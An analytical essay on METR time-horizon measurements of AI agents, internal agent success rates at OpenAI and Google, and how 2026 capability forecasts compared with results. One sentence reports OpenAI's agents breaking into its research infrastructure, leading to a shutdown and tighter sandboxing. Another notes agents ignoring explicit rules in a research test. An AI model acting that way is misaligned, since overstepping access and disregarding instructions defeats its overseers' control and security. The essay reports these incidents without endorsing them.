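Those hours depend on human times that are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. METR already relied on estimates for most of the long tasks in TH1.1, and the problem gets worse as tasks get longer, because fewer people are willing and able to finish them. When only some people succeed, their times can be corrected by dividing by the share who did. METR did this for one set of computer tasks in its July 2025 study of other benchmarks. The share was 72%, so a ten-minute task counted as almost 14 minutes. If nobody succeeds, the correction is impossible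 because it would divide by zero, and an expert's estimate may be the only figure available.

If the experts put every week-long task at twice its true length, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be 20 hours instead of 40, and a month-long horizon would be at least one doubling further away. The growth rate would change less. Going from GPT-4o's five minutes in May 2024 to 40 hours in September 2026 takes 8.9 doublings, or one every 3.1 months. If the horizon were 20 hours, it would be one every 3.5 months.

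How METR chooses tasks may also affect the trend. In its January clarification, METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. That keeps a suite useful for longer. But leaving out tasks that models already solve makes their first horizons on the new suite look too short, and later growth looks too fast because the suite also leaves out tasks that seem far beyond them. Each new suite can introduce these biases again, so a trend line across two suites may bend where they meet even if the models have improved steadily.

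It is also unclear what a horizon of months would mean. METR points out in the same clarification that most projects that take people months involve working with others, whereas all of its tasks at the time were self-contained, with no back-and-forth with a person. An agent with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project alone, or it might need the feedback that a manager normally gives. METR says that its tasks don't determine which interpretation is right.

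### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Someone who chooses a new research direction may not know for a year whether the choice was good, and colleagues may disagree even then. Naam argues that automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clearly defined tasks and away from messy real work, even within computer science. METR chose work related to automating AI research for the tests of judgement.

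In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, which is METR's own work, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models did better. METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

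These two findings seem to conflict, and the press accounts don't explain what the bar was. Faisal even writes in the summary line that no model cleared it, which contradicts the rating for Opus 5.5. METR most likely set the bar below the standard a design must meet for METR to use it in research. If so, Opus 5.5 has roughly reached a minimum standard but hasn't yet designed an evaluation that METR would want to run. A forecaster waiting for agents to take over this work shouldn't count the result as a success.

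The improvement over one year doesn't give a growth rate, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" rank the models without measuring the distance between them. A design that METR would use could be three months or three years away.

A model that scores zero useful designs may still be able to produce some. If METR had rated 20 designs from one model and rejected them all, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row. Researchers also discard many of their own ideas, so a model that mostly produces unusable designs isn't necessarily far behind them. The press accounts compare models with people only on METR's other main test of judgement.

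In that test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is a different skill from designing an evaluation, because the arguments already exist and the model has to recognise which are good. An agent on a long research project needs a similar skill to decide which of its preliminary results are worth pursuing. Philosophy is an unusual place to test this because it has no answer key. The standard has to come from people's judgement, so a model might lose marks for a defensible view that the graders don't share. The result is evidence that models are weaker than people at judging arguments, but not much evidence of how they would judge the results of an experiment.

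METR has only a few judgement tasks so far. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". He expects trends in them to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the faculty at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

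So forecasters have a fast and fairly well-measured trend for work that a program can check, but almost no trend for work that requires judgement. They could assume that judgement improves at the same pace but some years behind. METR's earlier comparison of different fields shows when that kind of assumption works and when it fails.

### Same growth, different starting points

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, using scores that others had published. Most benchmarks report only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to fit both a model's horizon and the slope of its success curve. METR therefore assumed the average slope from its own tasks and looked for the horizon that would produce the published score.

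This shortcut can produce large errors. Suppose every problem on a benchmark takes a person ten minutes and a model solves 90% of them. On METR's average slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so the model's success rate would fall to 50% on tasks of about two hours. If the benchmark's true slope is twice as steep, the correct figure is 36 minutes. METR found this kind of error on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where the shortcut gave strong models horizons that were much too long. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut was usually within 25% of the full method.

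The table gives the results for the leading models of early 2025.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Time between failures used instead | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful value | – |

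The horizons are now badly out of date. The longest software horizon has grown 24-fold, from about 100 minutes to about a working week. If the computer-use horizon had grown equally fast, it would have risen from between 1 and 2.5 minutes to between 24 minutes and an hour. This range is projected from 2025 rates rather than measured.

Applying the software trend to computer use would mean keeping its doubling time and shifting the dates later. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months each, which matches METR's judgment that computer use was about two years behind. Whether the delay lasts depends on its cause. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of METR's two computer-use benchmarks, found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. If poor clicking is the main problem, better tools could remove most of the delay at once. METR doubts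 that clicking explains the whole gap, because models also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image.

AI may be even further behind on physical work. METR's January clarification puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee at only about two minutes, compared with about two hours for software tasks.

Self-driving software improved at a different rate, and that difference matters far more over long periods. Over five years, performance improves eightfold with a doubling time of 20 months, but about 33,000-fold with a doubling time of four months. A forecaster who applied the software trend to self-driving would be further off every year, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast could not correct the error.

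METR saw no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential. It suggested that even fields with horizons of seconds to minutes might reach days to weeks within five years. To grow from two minutes to a 40-hour week in five years, a horizon must double every six months or slightly faster. That pace would have been plausible for computer use, given its 2025 growth rate, but a field that started at two minutes and improved at the rate of self-driving would reach only 16 minutes in the same period.

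### When longer or dearer tasks aren't harder

All these comparisons assume that longer tasks are harder for AI, and METR found that this sometimes isn't true. On a video benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline suggests its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. This doesn't mean the model could do 16 hours of human work, because a person can skip through a long video to find the relevant part, and a question about a long video may need no more steps of reasoning than one about a short clip.

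SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices, is more troubling for a software forecast because its tasks look much like METR's. A job's price should roughly indicate how many hours an engineer would need, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to price. METR found this surprising, and its January clarification still couldn't explain it.

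When success hardly depends on price, calculating a "price horizon" gives absurd results. Suppose each doubling of a job's price raises the odds of failure by only 5%, and a model completes 40% of $1,000 jobs. Its price horizon, where the fitted curve reaches 50%, is under $4. If a better model completes 60% of the same jobs, its horizon is more than $250,000. A moderate improvement would therefore raise the horizon more than 70,000-fold. METR recommends instead reporting the share of the total money earned or the percentage of jobs completed.

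The finding has two possible explanations. Prices may be a poor guide to working time, perhaps because clients misjudge the work or pay extra for urgent jobs, in which case SWE-Lancer is no reason to doubt METR's method. Or jobs that take people longer may not be much harder for AI in this kind of freelance work, in which case forecasters couldn't safely use METR's trend even for ordinary programming. Timing engineers on the SWE-Lancer jobs would show which explanation is right. The result comes from a single model from late 2024, so it doesn't refute the trend in METR's own tasks, but it is a reason to check a new field before extending the trend to it.

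METR could compare only fields that already had suitable benchmarks, and it suspects that people build benchmarks mainly where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test. METR also had too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields tend to catch up or get stuck. The skills where agents lag matter most for automating AI research, because people have to keep doing whatever agents can't. If an agent can finish a week's programming but can't design an evaluation worth running, a forecaster can't use the doubling time for programming to predict when researchers can hand over the whole job.

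## Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google compared with the benchmark forecasts

OpenAI's researchers hand parts of their job to agents, and the company tracks the agents' success rate. Between March and October 2026, it rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On METR's new suite, however, GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person about a week. Naam argues that benchmark forecasts overstate both what agents can do in real work and how fast they are improving at it.

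### Counting successes in real use

METR writes its tasks in advance and gives the same ones to every model. OpenAI looks back at what its staff asked coding agents to do. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

In its September report, OpenAI said it used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded and grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Naam notes that OpenAI updated the method for its November report, which Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates to November 18.

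Leaving out uncertain outcomes can skew the reported success rate considerably. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

The September and November figures also may not be directly comparable. In the data to July, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The November figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own, which is closer to METR's standard.

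The table gives the November success rates for five kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports the figures for technical questions and for building environments.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
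| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | 25% |

Success rates also varied across the broader categories. From August to October, according to TechRadar, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure. How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to difficulty across such different jobs. Someone who watches a training run for four hours may have to make only a few decisions, while someone who writes serving code for four hours can make a mistake at almost any point.

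TechRadar adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct. A classifier that missed those mistakes would count the task as done, so some of the recorded successes may be incomplete. Even so, in an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024.

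### Naam's argument

Naam accepts that METR's chart may correctly describe performance on METR's tasks. He objects to using it to predict when AI will take over AI research, which is much messier than tasks that a program can score.

Naam estimates from OpenAI's data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. OpenAI's own figures imply a shorter length, but Naam raised the estimate to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment makes little difference to his conclusions.

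Google published a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon, and Naam puts the 80% horizon on that chart at about nine minutes. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth. Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work with humans still involved. That fits Naam's view, but research could also fail to speed up for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

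Naam compares these horizons with the ones that forecasters infer from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five index points. The inferred horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long. He adds that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

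A gap of this size would matter less if real work improved as fast as benchmarks. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, agents would reach today's benchmark horizon on real tasks in about 20 months. Naam likewise notes that even a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings. His case against the forecasts therefore depends heavily on his claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If growth stays that slow, the gap will keep widening.

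### Whose 16 minutes

Much of the difference in level may come from measuring different people's working time. METR timed people who were new to each task, and in the small test by Kwa and colleagues, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff.

If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own specialists would take, a 16-minute task could take one of METR's testers between 80 minutes and almost five hours. The gap to the nine-hour benchmark figure would then shrink from a factor of 33 to between about 2 and 7. Naam rejects this as a full explanation because he takes the difference between experts and testers to be at most tenfold, which would still leave a gap of about a factor of three.

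The reply works only if the estimates refer to specialists. OpenAI's September report describes task length as the time "a human" would take, which could equally mean a competent programmer who is new to the project. In that case OpenAI's estimates would be close to METR's, and most of Naam's gap would remain.

The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain, because nobody measured the nine hours directly. The 80% horizon METR measured for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. OpenAI's agents in October were newer and may well have had a longer benchmark horizon, but estimating how much longer requires a conversion that had already become less reliable for models after GPT-5.

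The lengths of OpenAI's tasks are also estimates, and errors in them can lower the 80% horizon even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose the group of tasks marked as taking 15 minutes includes some that really take two hours. Agents will fail many of those, which lowers the group's success rate. Some easy tasks will also be marked as longer than they are, which raises the success rate in the groups for longer tasks. The curve of success against task length becomes flatter, so it reaches 80% only at a very short length. METR has the same problem, but it timed people on many of its shorter tasks, where its 80% horizons lie. If OpenAI's estimates for short tasks were as far off as those of the SWE-bench Verified annotators, an estimated 16 minutes could really be an hour.

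### Unclear instructions and uneven work

METR makes sure its tasks are clear enough for a stranger to complete. A researcher working alongside an agent has less reason to be that clear, because it's often quicker to type one vague sentence and correct the agent later. Some of the failures at OpenAI may therefore reflect vague requests that researchers expected to clarify as they went. Lee points out that in real workplaces it's sometimes unclear what needs doing, and that goals change as people work.

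Whether to correct for this depends on the purpose of the forecast. A forecast of what an agent could do with careful instructions should exclude impossible requests, as Naam tried to do. But a forecast of how much work a company will hand over to agents should keep most of the vague requests, because writing a precise one takes a person's time.

Better instructions may not help much with longer research, either. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, describes a test in which the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers set down their main research questions. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power, to answer them. Those researchers rejected both of the papers the agents produced.

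The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They also ignored explicit rules about exploration time and paper length, so vague requests can't be the whole explanation. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, the test supports Naam's view that success on tasks a program can score doesn't carry over easily to open-ended research.

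The variety of real work also affects the 80% horizon. Suppose half of a company's tasks are like monitoring, with 79% success at every length, and half are like writing serving code, with 25%. Average success is then 52% at every length, so the company's work has no 80% horizon. A researcher could still hand over several hours of monitoring and expect it to go well about four times out of five. Sixteen minutes is therefore a sensible limit only for tasks chosen at random.

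### The same data, fast or flat

The rough calculation of growth below uses OpenAI's two main pairs of figures. It is an illustration for comparison, and neither OpenAI nor Naam published it. It treats all tasks in the two- to four-hour group as taking 2.8 hours and all those in the four- to eight-hour group as taking 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale. It then draws a logistic curve through the two success rates.

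In March, the odds of success were 0.30 (23 to 77) for the shorter group and 0.15 for the longer one, so doubling the length halved the odds. At that rate, halving the length about 1.7 times raises the odds from 0.30 to 1, which puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which takes two more halvings and gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes.

By October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, so doubling the task length reduced them by only 37%. The 50% horizon was 2.2 hours. Because the odds now changed so slowly with length, that length had to be halved three times to reach odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success, so the 80% horizon was only about 16 minutes.

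| Method | Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each month | 50% | 50 min | 2.2 h | 5 months |
| Separate slope for each month | 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| Same slope in both months | 50% | 37 min | 2.5 h | 3.5 months |
| Same slope in both months | 80% | 7 min | 28 min | 3.5 months |

With separate slopes, the 50% horizon more than doubles in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changes. The agents' odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. The larger gain on the longer tasks flattened the curve and held the 80% horizon down.

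Some of the flattening is probably an artifact. Taken literally, the curves imply that the October agents did worse than the March agents on every task shorter than about eight minutes and failed one-minute tasks twice as often. That seems unlikely, given how much better the October agents were at long tasks.

The last two rows of the table avoid that result by giving both curves the average of the two slopes. Both horizons then grow fourfold, doubling about every 3.5 months. METR's data give some support for this choice, since a shared slope predicted missing results in that data better than a separate slope for each model. But using a shared slope means assuming that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, which is part of what Naam disputes.

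The 80% estimates are also very sensitive to small errors. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the curve with its own slope would put the 80% horizon at 36 minutes, and with 40% it would be two minutes. The 50% horizon would only move between 2.4 and 1.8 hours. A success rate of 35% measured on 50 sessions, the minimum that OpenAI accepted in September, has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points. OpenAI may have had far more sessions, but that wouldn't correct errors in the classifier or the estimated task lengths.

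A logistic curve fits any two success rates that fall with task length perfectly, so these figures can't be used to check the curve's shape. They also don't directly measure success on tasks shorter than two hours, where both 80% horizons lie. The 16 minutes calculated here agrees with Naam's figure, but this doesn't confirm the result, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. OpenAI's September report sorted tasks into several groups by length, and the success rates for groups under an hour would be much better evidence for the 80% horizon.

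OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index allows a comparison within one company. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* reports that it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, the benchmark horizon would double every 3.7 months. The 80% horizon with separate slopes doubles much more slowly than that, the 50% horizon with separate slopes somewhat more slowly, and both horizons with a shared slope at almost the same rate. Naam could be right that real work is improving more slowly, but the two published groups aren't enough to show it.

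Naam's claim covers June to October, which is a shorter period than this calculation uses and an unusual one. On July 20, after its agents broke into its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments and then restored it with tighter restrictions. From August 7, it also required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. These measures mainly targeted training and experiments, so they may have had little effect on everyday coding agents. Still, four months that include such a disruption are a poor basis for estimating a long-term growth rate.

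Naam also had little data from Anthropic, where METR found that the capability index had recently been rising about twice as fast as before. thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and argues that simply extrapolating the result would put self-improving AI less than a year away. Naam objects to the redactions in METR's report and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Even if AI caused most of it, an index based on benchmarks can't show whether agents' success at everyday research tasks rose equally fast.

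### When the tasks change

OpenAI's researchers choose new tasks every day, and the company warns that part of the rise in success may reflect changes in what they delegate. The warning applies to both groups of tasks, and such changes could raise or lower the success rate.

Researchers who learn what agents are good at will give them more of that work. In the example with equal amounts of monitoring and serving code, average success was 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, success would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. There is some evidence of such a shift. OpenAI saw notable increases in agents' output on technical help and monitoring between January and August, and agents had high success rates on similar work in the November figures. But to explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%, monitoring's share of a mix of monitoring and serving code would have to grow by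 43 percentage points, which seems too much for seven months.

Better agents also encourage people to make harder requests. OpenAI observed that researchers handed over more high-level and long tasks as the year went on. If the tasks in each group became harder in ways that their estimated length doesn't capture, the agents improved more than their success rates suggest. This could explain some of the slow growth in the length of task that agents complete with 80% success.

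People also rarely delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail. OpenAI's success rates therefore probably overstate how well agents would do on all of its research, and Naam's figure of 16 minutes may even be too high.

OpenAI could remove the effect of changing tasks by saving a sample of requests, along with the code they referred to, and giving the same sample to each new model. If it also timed a few of its researchers and some outside contractors on some of those tasks, it would learn how much of the 33-fold gap comes from whose time it counts. According to METR's clarification, converting the results into a speed-up of research would also require measuring how long people spend writing requests, waiting for agents and checking their work, for example from screen recordings.

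## Forecasts for 2026 compared with what happened

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best AI agent's 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, after joining METR, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. By late November, the best horizon METR had reported was about 40 hours, at the upper end of her range.

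### How Cotra arrived at 24 hours

Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and at that pace the best model would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She thought growth might have sped up recently, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours.

The table shows the doubling times her figures require, starting from the release of Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and its first estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes.

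| Best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | Place in Cotra's forecasts | Doubling time required | Closest METR trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 h | 20th percentile, January | 8.1 months | Slower than all of them |
| 24 h | Median, January | 5.7 months | TH1.0, models since 2023 (5.4 months) |
| 40 h | 80th percentile, January | 4.3 months | TH1.1, models since 2023 (4.3 months) |
| 100 h | New guess, March | 3.0 months | TH1.1, models since 2024 (2.9 months) |

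Cotra's median was therefore close to the trend since 2023 on METR's old task suite. Two weeks after her forecast, METR switched to a new suite, TH1.1, on which the trend for the same years was steep enough to reach her 80th percentile. Her forecast looked low partly because METR changed suites.

Then METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. One doubling in the remaining 11 months would bring the horizon to 24 hours, and even the 207-day trend would bring it to 36. Cotra knew the estimate had a wide interval, so she also looked at how agents did on long tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Other agents had written a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that agents would exceed 100 hours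 on METR's kind of task by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

Cotra had another reason to expect very long horizons. A month-long project, unlike a one-hour bug fix, often splits into pieces that different people can do at once. If that holds for agents too, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make progress on far longer projects, with some managing others. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

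The 12-hour estimate was a weak reason to abandon the January forecast. On the better-supported curve described earlier, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 207 days from there, it reaches 25 hours at the end of the year, almost exactly Cotra's original median. Her count of solved tasks adds less evidence than it seems to, because the 12-hour estimate was based on those same successes. The browser and the compiler were separate evidence, but they had unusually precise specifications, and we can't tell from a few published successes how often agents fail at such jobs.

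### A survey that METR's chart nearly overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and members of the public. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would achieve by the end of the year. The longest at the start was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part, counting only those who had also completed the panel's first survey.

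On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast and within 10% of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

The medians almost exactly match the long-run trend, in which task length doubles every 207 days. At that rate, 1.5 hours at the survey's launch would grow to 3.5 hours by the end of the year, 255 days later. With a doubling time of four months, it would grow to 6.4 hours. As a group, the panelists forecast as if growth had never sped up, though they may have reasoned in other ways.

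The panelists also started from an outdated figure. The 1.5 hours was for the best model METR had finished measuring, but a better one already existed. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so it was probably testing Mythos Preview while many panelists were answering. Forecasts of METR's next published value need to account for models it hasn't finished measuring.

The panel's longer forecasts are harder to defend. The median forecast for when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes 1.4 doublings, which would be complete by early 2027 even at seven months each. The experts' two medians are consistent only if growth slows to one doubling every 29 months or more after 2026. Some panelists may have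 read "eight hours or more" as including much longer tasks, which would justify a later date. The medians may also come from different people. But a gap this large suggests that many panelists didn't derive their date from the trend.

### The METR staff poll and questions nobody can settle

In late 2025, a METR researcher informally asked colleagues how long the best 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. According to a comment on the play-money prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, they gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours (12 respondents) and 29% that it would exceed 32 hours (10 respondents). Interpolating between the two gives a median of about 22 hours, close to Cotra's. The best measured horizon was then 2 hours 42 minutes, so the median implies a doubling roughly every 4.4 months, which almost exactly matches TH1.1's trend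 since 2023.

The poll applied only if METR could still report something like its usual number, which respondents thought was about 60% likely. Their doubt came from a shortage of tasks longer than eight hours, and it proved justified in May, when Mythos Preview reached the suite's 16-hour limit. As of early September, the latest entry in METR's public log of measurements was from May 8. TH1.1 therefore can't show whether any model has passed Cotra's 24 hours or the poll's 32.

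TH2 has tasks long enough to do so, and Faisal relays the report of about 40 hours, a working week, for GPT-6 Astra. Whether that figure can settle a question written for an older suite is open to interpretation. For example, the market's rules allow it to end without a result if METR stops publishing a headline figure and its new benchmarks are too different to compare with its mid-2025 estimates.

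| Forecast | Nearest METR value by late November 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January: 24 h at 50% success by the end of 2026 | About 40 h on TH2 | Open until the end of the year; impossible to settle on TH1.1 |
| Cotra, March: over 100 h at 50% | About 40 h on TH2 | Open; depends on a further measurement |
| METR staff: 68% chance of more than 16 h at 50% | At least 16 h on TH1.1, about 40 h on TH2 | Happened, if TH2 counts |
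| METR staff: 29% chance of more than 32 h at 50% | About 40 h on TH2 | Happened, if TH2 counts; impossible to settle on TH1.1 |
| Survey, public: 3 h at 80% | 3 h 06 min on TH1.1 | Passed on May 8 |
| Survey, experts and superforecasters: 3.4 h and 3.5 h at 80% | 3 h 06 min on TH1.1 | Probably passed since |
| Survey: eight-hour tasks at 80% in 2028, 2030 or 2037 | 3 h 06 min on TH1.1 | Open |

"Probably passed" is inferred from GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon. If the model's 80% horizon is a tenth to a quarter as long, as the different fits for Opus 4.6 suggest, it is between 4 and 10 hours.

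METR could make old questions easier to settle by testing some older models on both suites, as it did with 14 models in January. For example, if Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours on TH1.1 and seven on TH2, dividing GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours by the same ratio would give 29 hours. That would change the answer to the poll's 32-hour question from yes to no. Forecasts of scores on an unchanged benchmark avoid this problem, which is why the SWE-bench Verified forecast by Pimpale and colleagues was easy to check.

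A forecasting question also has to specify which models count. METR's public chart covers publicly available models, but according to Rodriguez, METR's researchers at Anthropic saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any public one. The best agent in existence can therefore have a different horizon from the best agent on the chart.

### Scoring a range against a range

A common way to score an interval forecast is to add its width to a penalty for missing:

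score = w + (2/α) × m

In this formula, w is the width of the interval, α is the probability the forecaster assigned to outcomes outside it, and m is how far the outcome fell outside it. Lower scores are better. The factor 2/α discourages overconfidence, because giving a narrower range than the forecaster believes in reduces w but increases the expected penalty for misses by more. Rules that reward honest probabilities in this way are called proper scoring rules, and Nguyen and Fithian used several of them to compare estimates of time horizons.

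Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours left a 20% chance on each side, so α is 0.4 and each doubling outside the range adds five points to her score. The range is 1.4 doublings wide, so she scores 1.4 if the true outcome is 40 hours. But nobody knows the outcome that precisely. With the 2.3-fold bias that ErnestScribbler considered, a published 40 hours might really be 17 or 92.

One solution is to score the forecast against each possible outcome and take a weighted average of the scores. The table does this with made-up weights. For comparison, it includes an imaginary forecast with a range just as wide but four times as high, centred near Cotra's March guess of 100 hours.

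| True horizon | Weight | Score for 15 to 40 h | Score for 60 to 160 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 h | 25% | 1.4 | 10.3 |
| 40 h | 50% | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 92 h | 25% | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Weighted average | | 2.9 | 5.1 |

The January range does better on GPT-6 Astra's result, but that model came out in September. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a new model at the end of December would have a horizon of about 85 hours. With the same weights around 85, the average scores would be 7.0 for the January range and 2.7 for the higher one, so the higher range would do better. One more doubling, which is within the measurement error for a single model, would therefore change whether Cotra's decision to revise her forecast looks right.

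This averaging suits a forecast of what agents can do. A forecast of the number METR will publish is judged against that number, so its range has to allow for measurement error. Cotra's range was probably too narrow for that. In January, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 spanned a factor of 11. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 60% interval spans a factor of 2.8. Cotra's 60% range, for a model almost a year away, spanned a factor of only 2.7. Some of the error affects all models equally and partly cancels when a forecast starts from a measured value, but a change of task suite can reintroduce it.

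The poll gave probabilities, so it can be graded with the Brier score used earlier. If TH2 counts, the staff score 0.10 on the 16-hour question and 0.50 on the 32-hour one. The average of 0.30 is slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to both. This is weak evidence about their skill, because any outcome above 32 hours settles both questions.

### Why the forecasts were low

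Relying on the long-run trend best explains the survey's error, since the survey medians are almost identical to the trend's predictions. It explains less of Cotra's error, because she had already raised her median, and almost none of the error in the staff poll, whose respondents assumed much faster growth.

Measurement noise probably made Cotra's January forecast look worse in March than it was. METR researcher David Rein warned about the Opus 4.6 result in a post quoted by Lee: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Noise especially affects questions about the best measured horizon, because the top estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. If three equally good models each had a typical random error of half a doubling, the highest of the three estimates would be about a third too high on average.

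Noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Extending the 207-day doubling trend from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on TH1.1 gives 14 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, but Astra's reported horizon is almost three times as long. Errors in both measurements and the change of suite could together produce a gap that large, though Epoch AI also found faster growth on measures that don't use human times.

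People have also read too much into single results that showed little progress. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5 as 25 minutes, compared with 20 for the previous leaders. A reader called this strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which predicted an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The reader was right that no model would reach four hours that year. But nine months after GPT-5, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, more than seven times GPT-5's, so the horizon had doubled about every three months.

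The remaining explanation is that progress really did speed up, and the main evidence for this is METR's study of Anthropic. According to the study, the speed-up began around October 2025, before Cotra's forecast and the survey, but outsiders had only a few months of noisy data in which to notice it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the redacted report "is missing too much", and Cotra wants far more and better evidence.

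thezvi blames forecasters' caution more than any recent surprise, arguing that many who shortened their timelines after the study were only making up for earlier failures to update. There is some support for this. Six weeks before the study, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi. But Anthropic's estimate came months after Cotra's forecast and the survey, so it doesn't show that those forecasters ignored good evidence.

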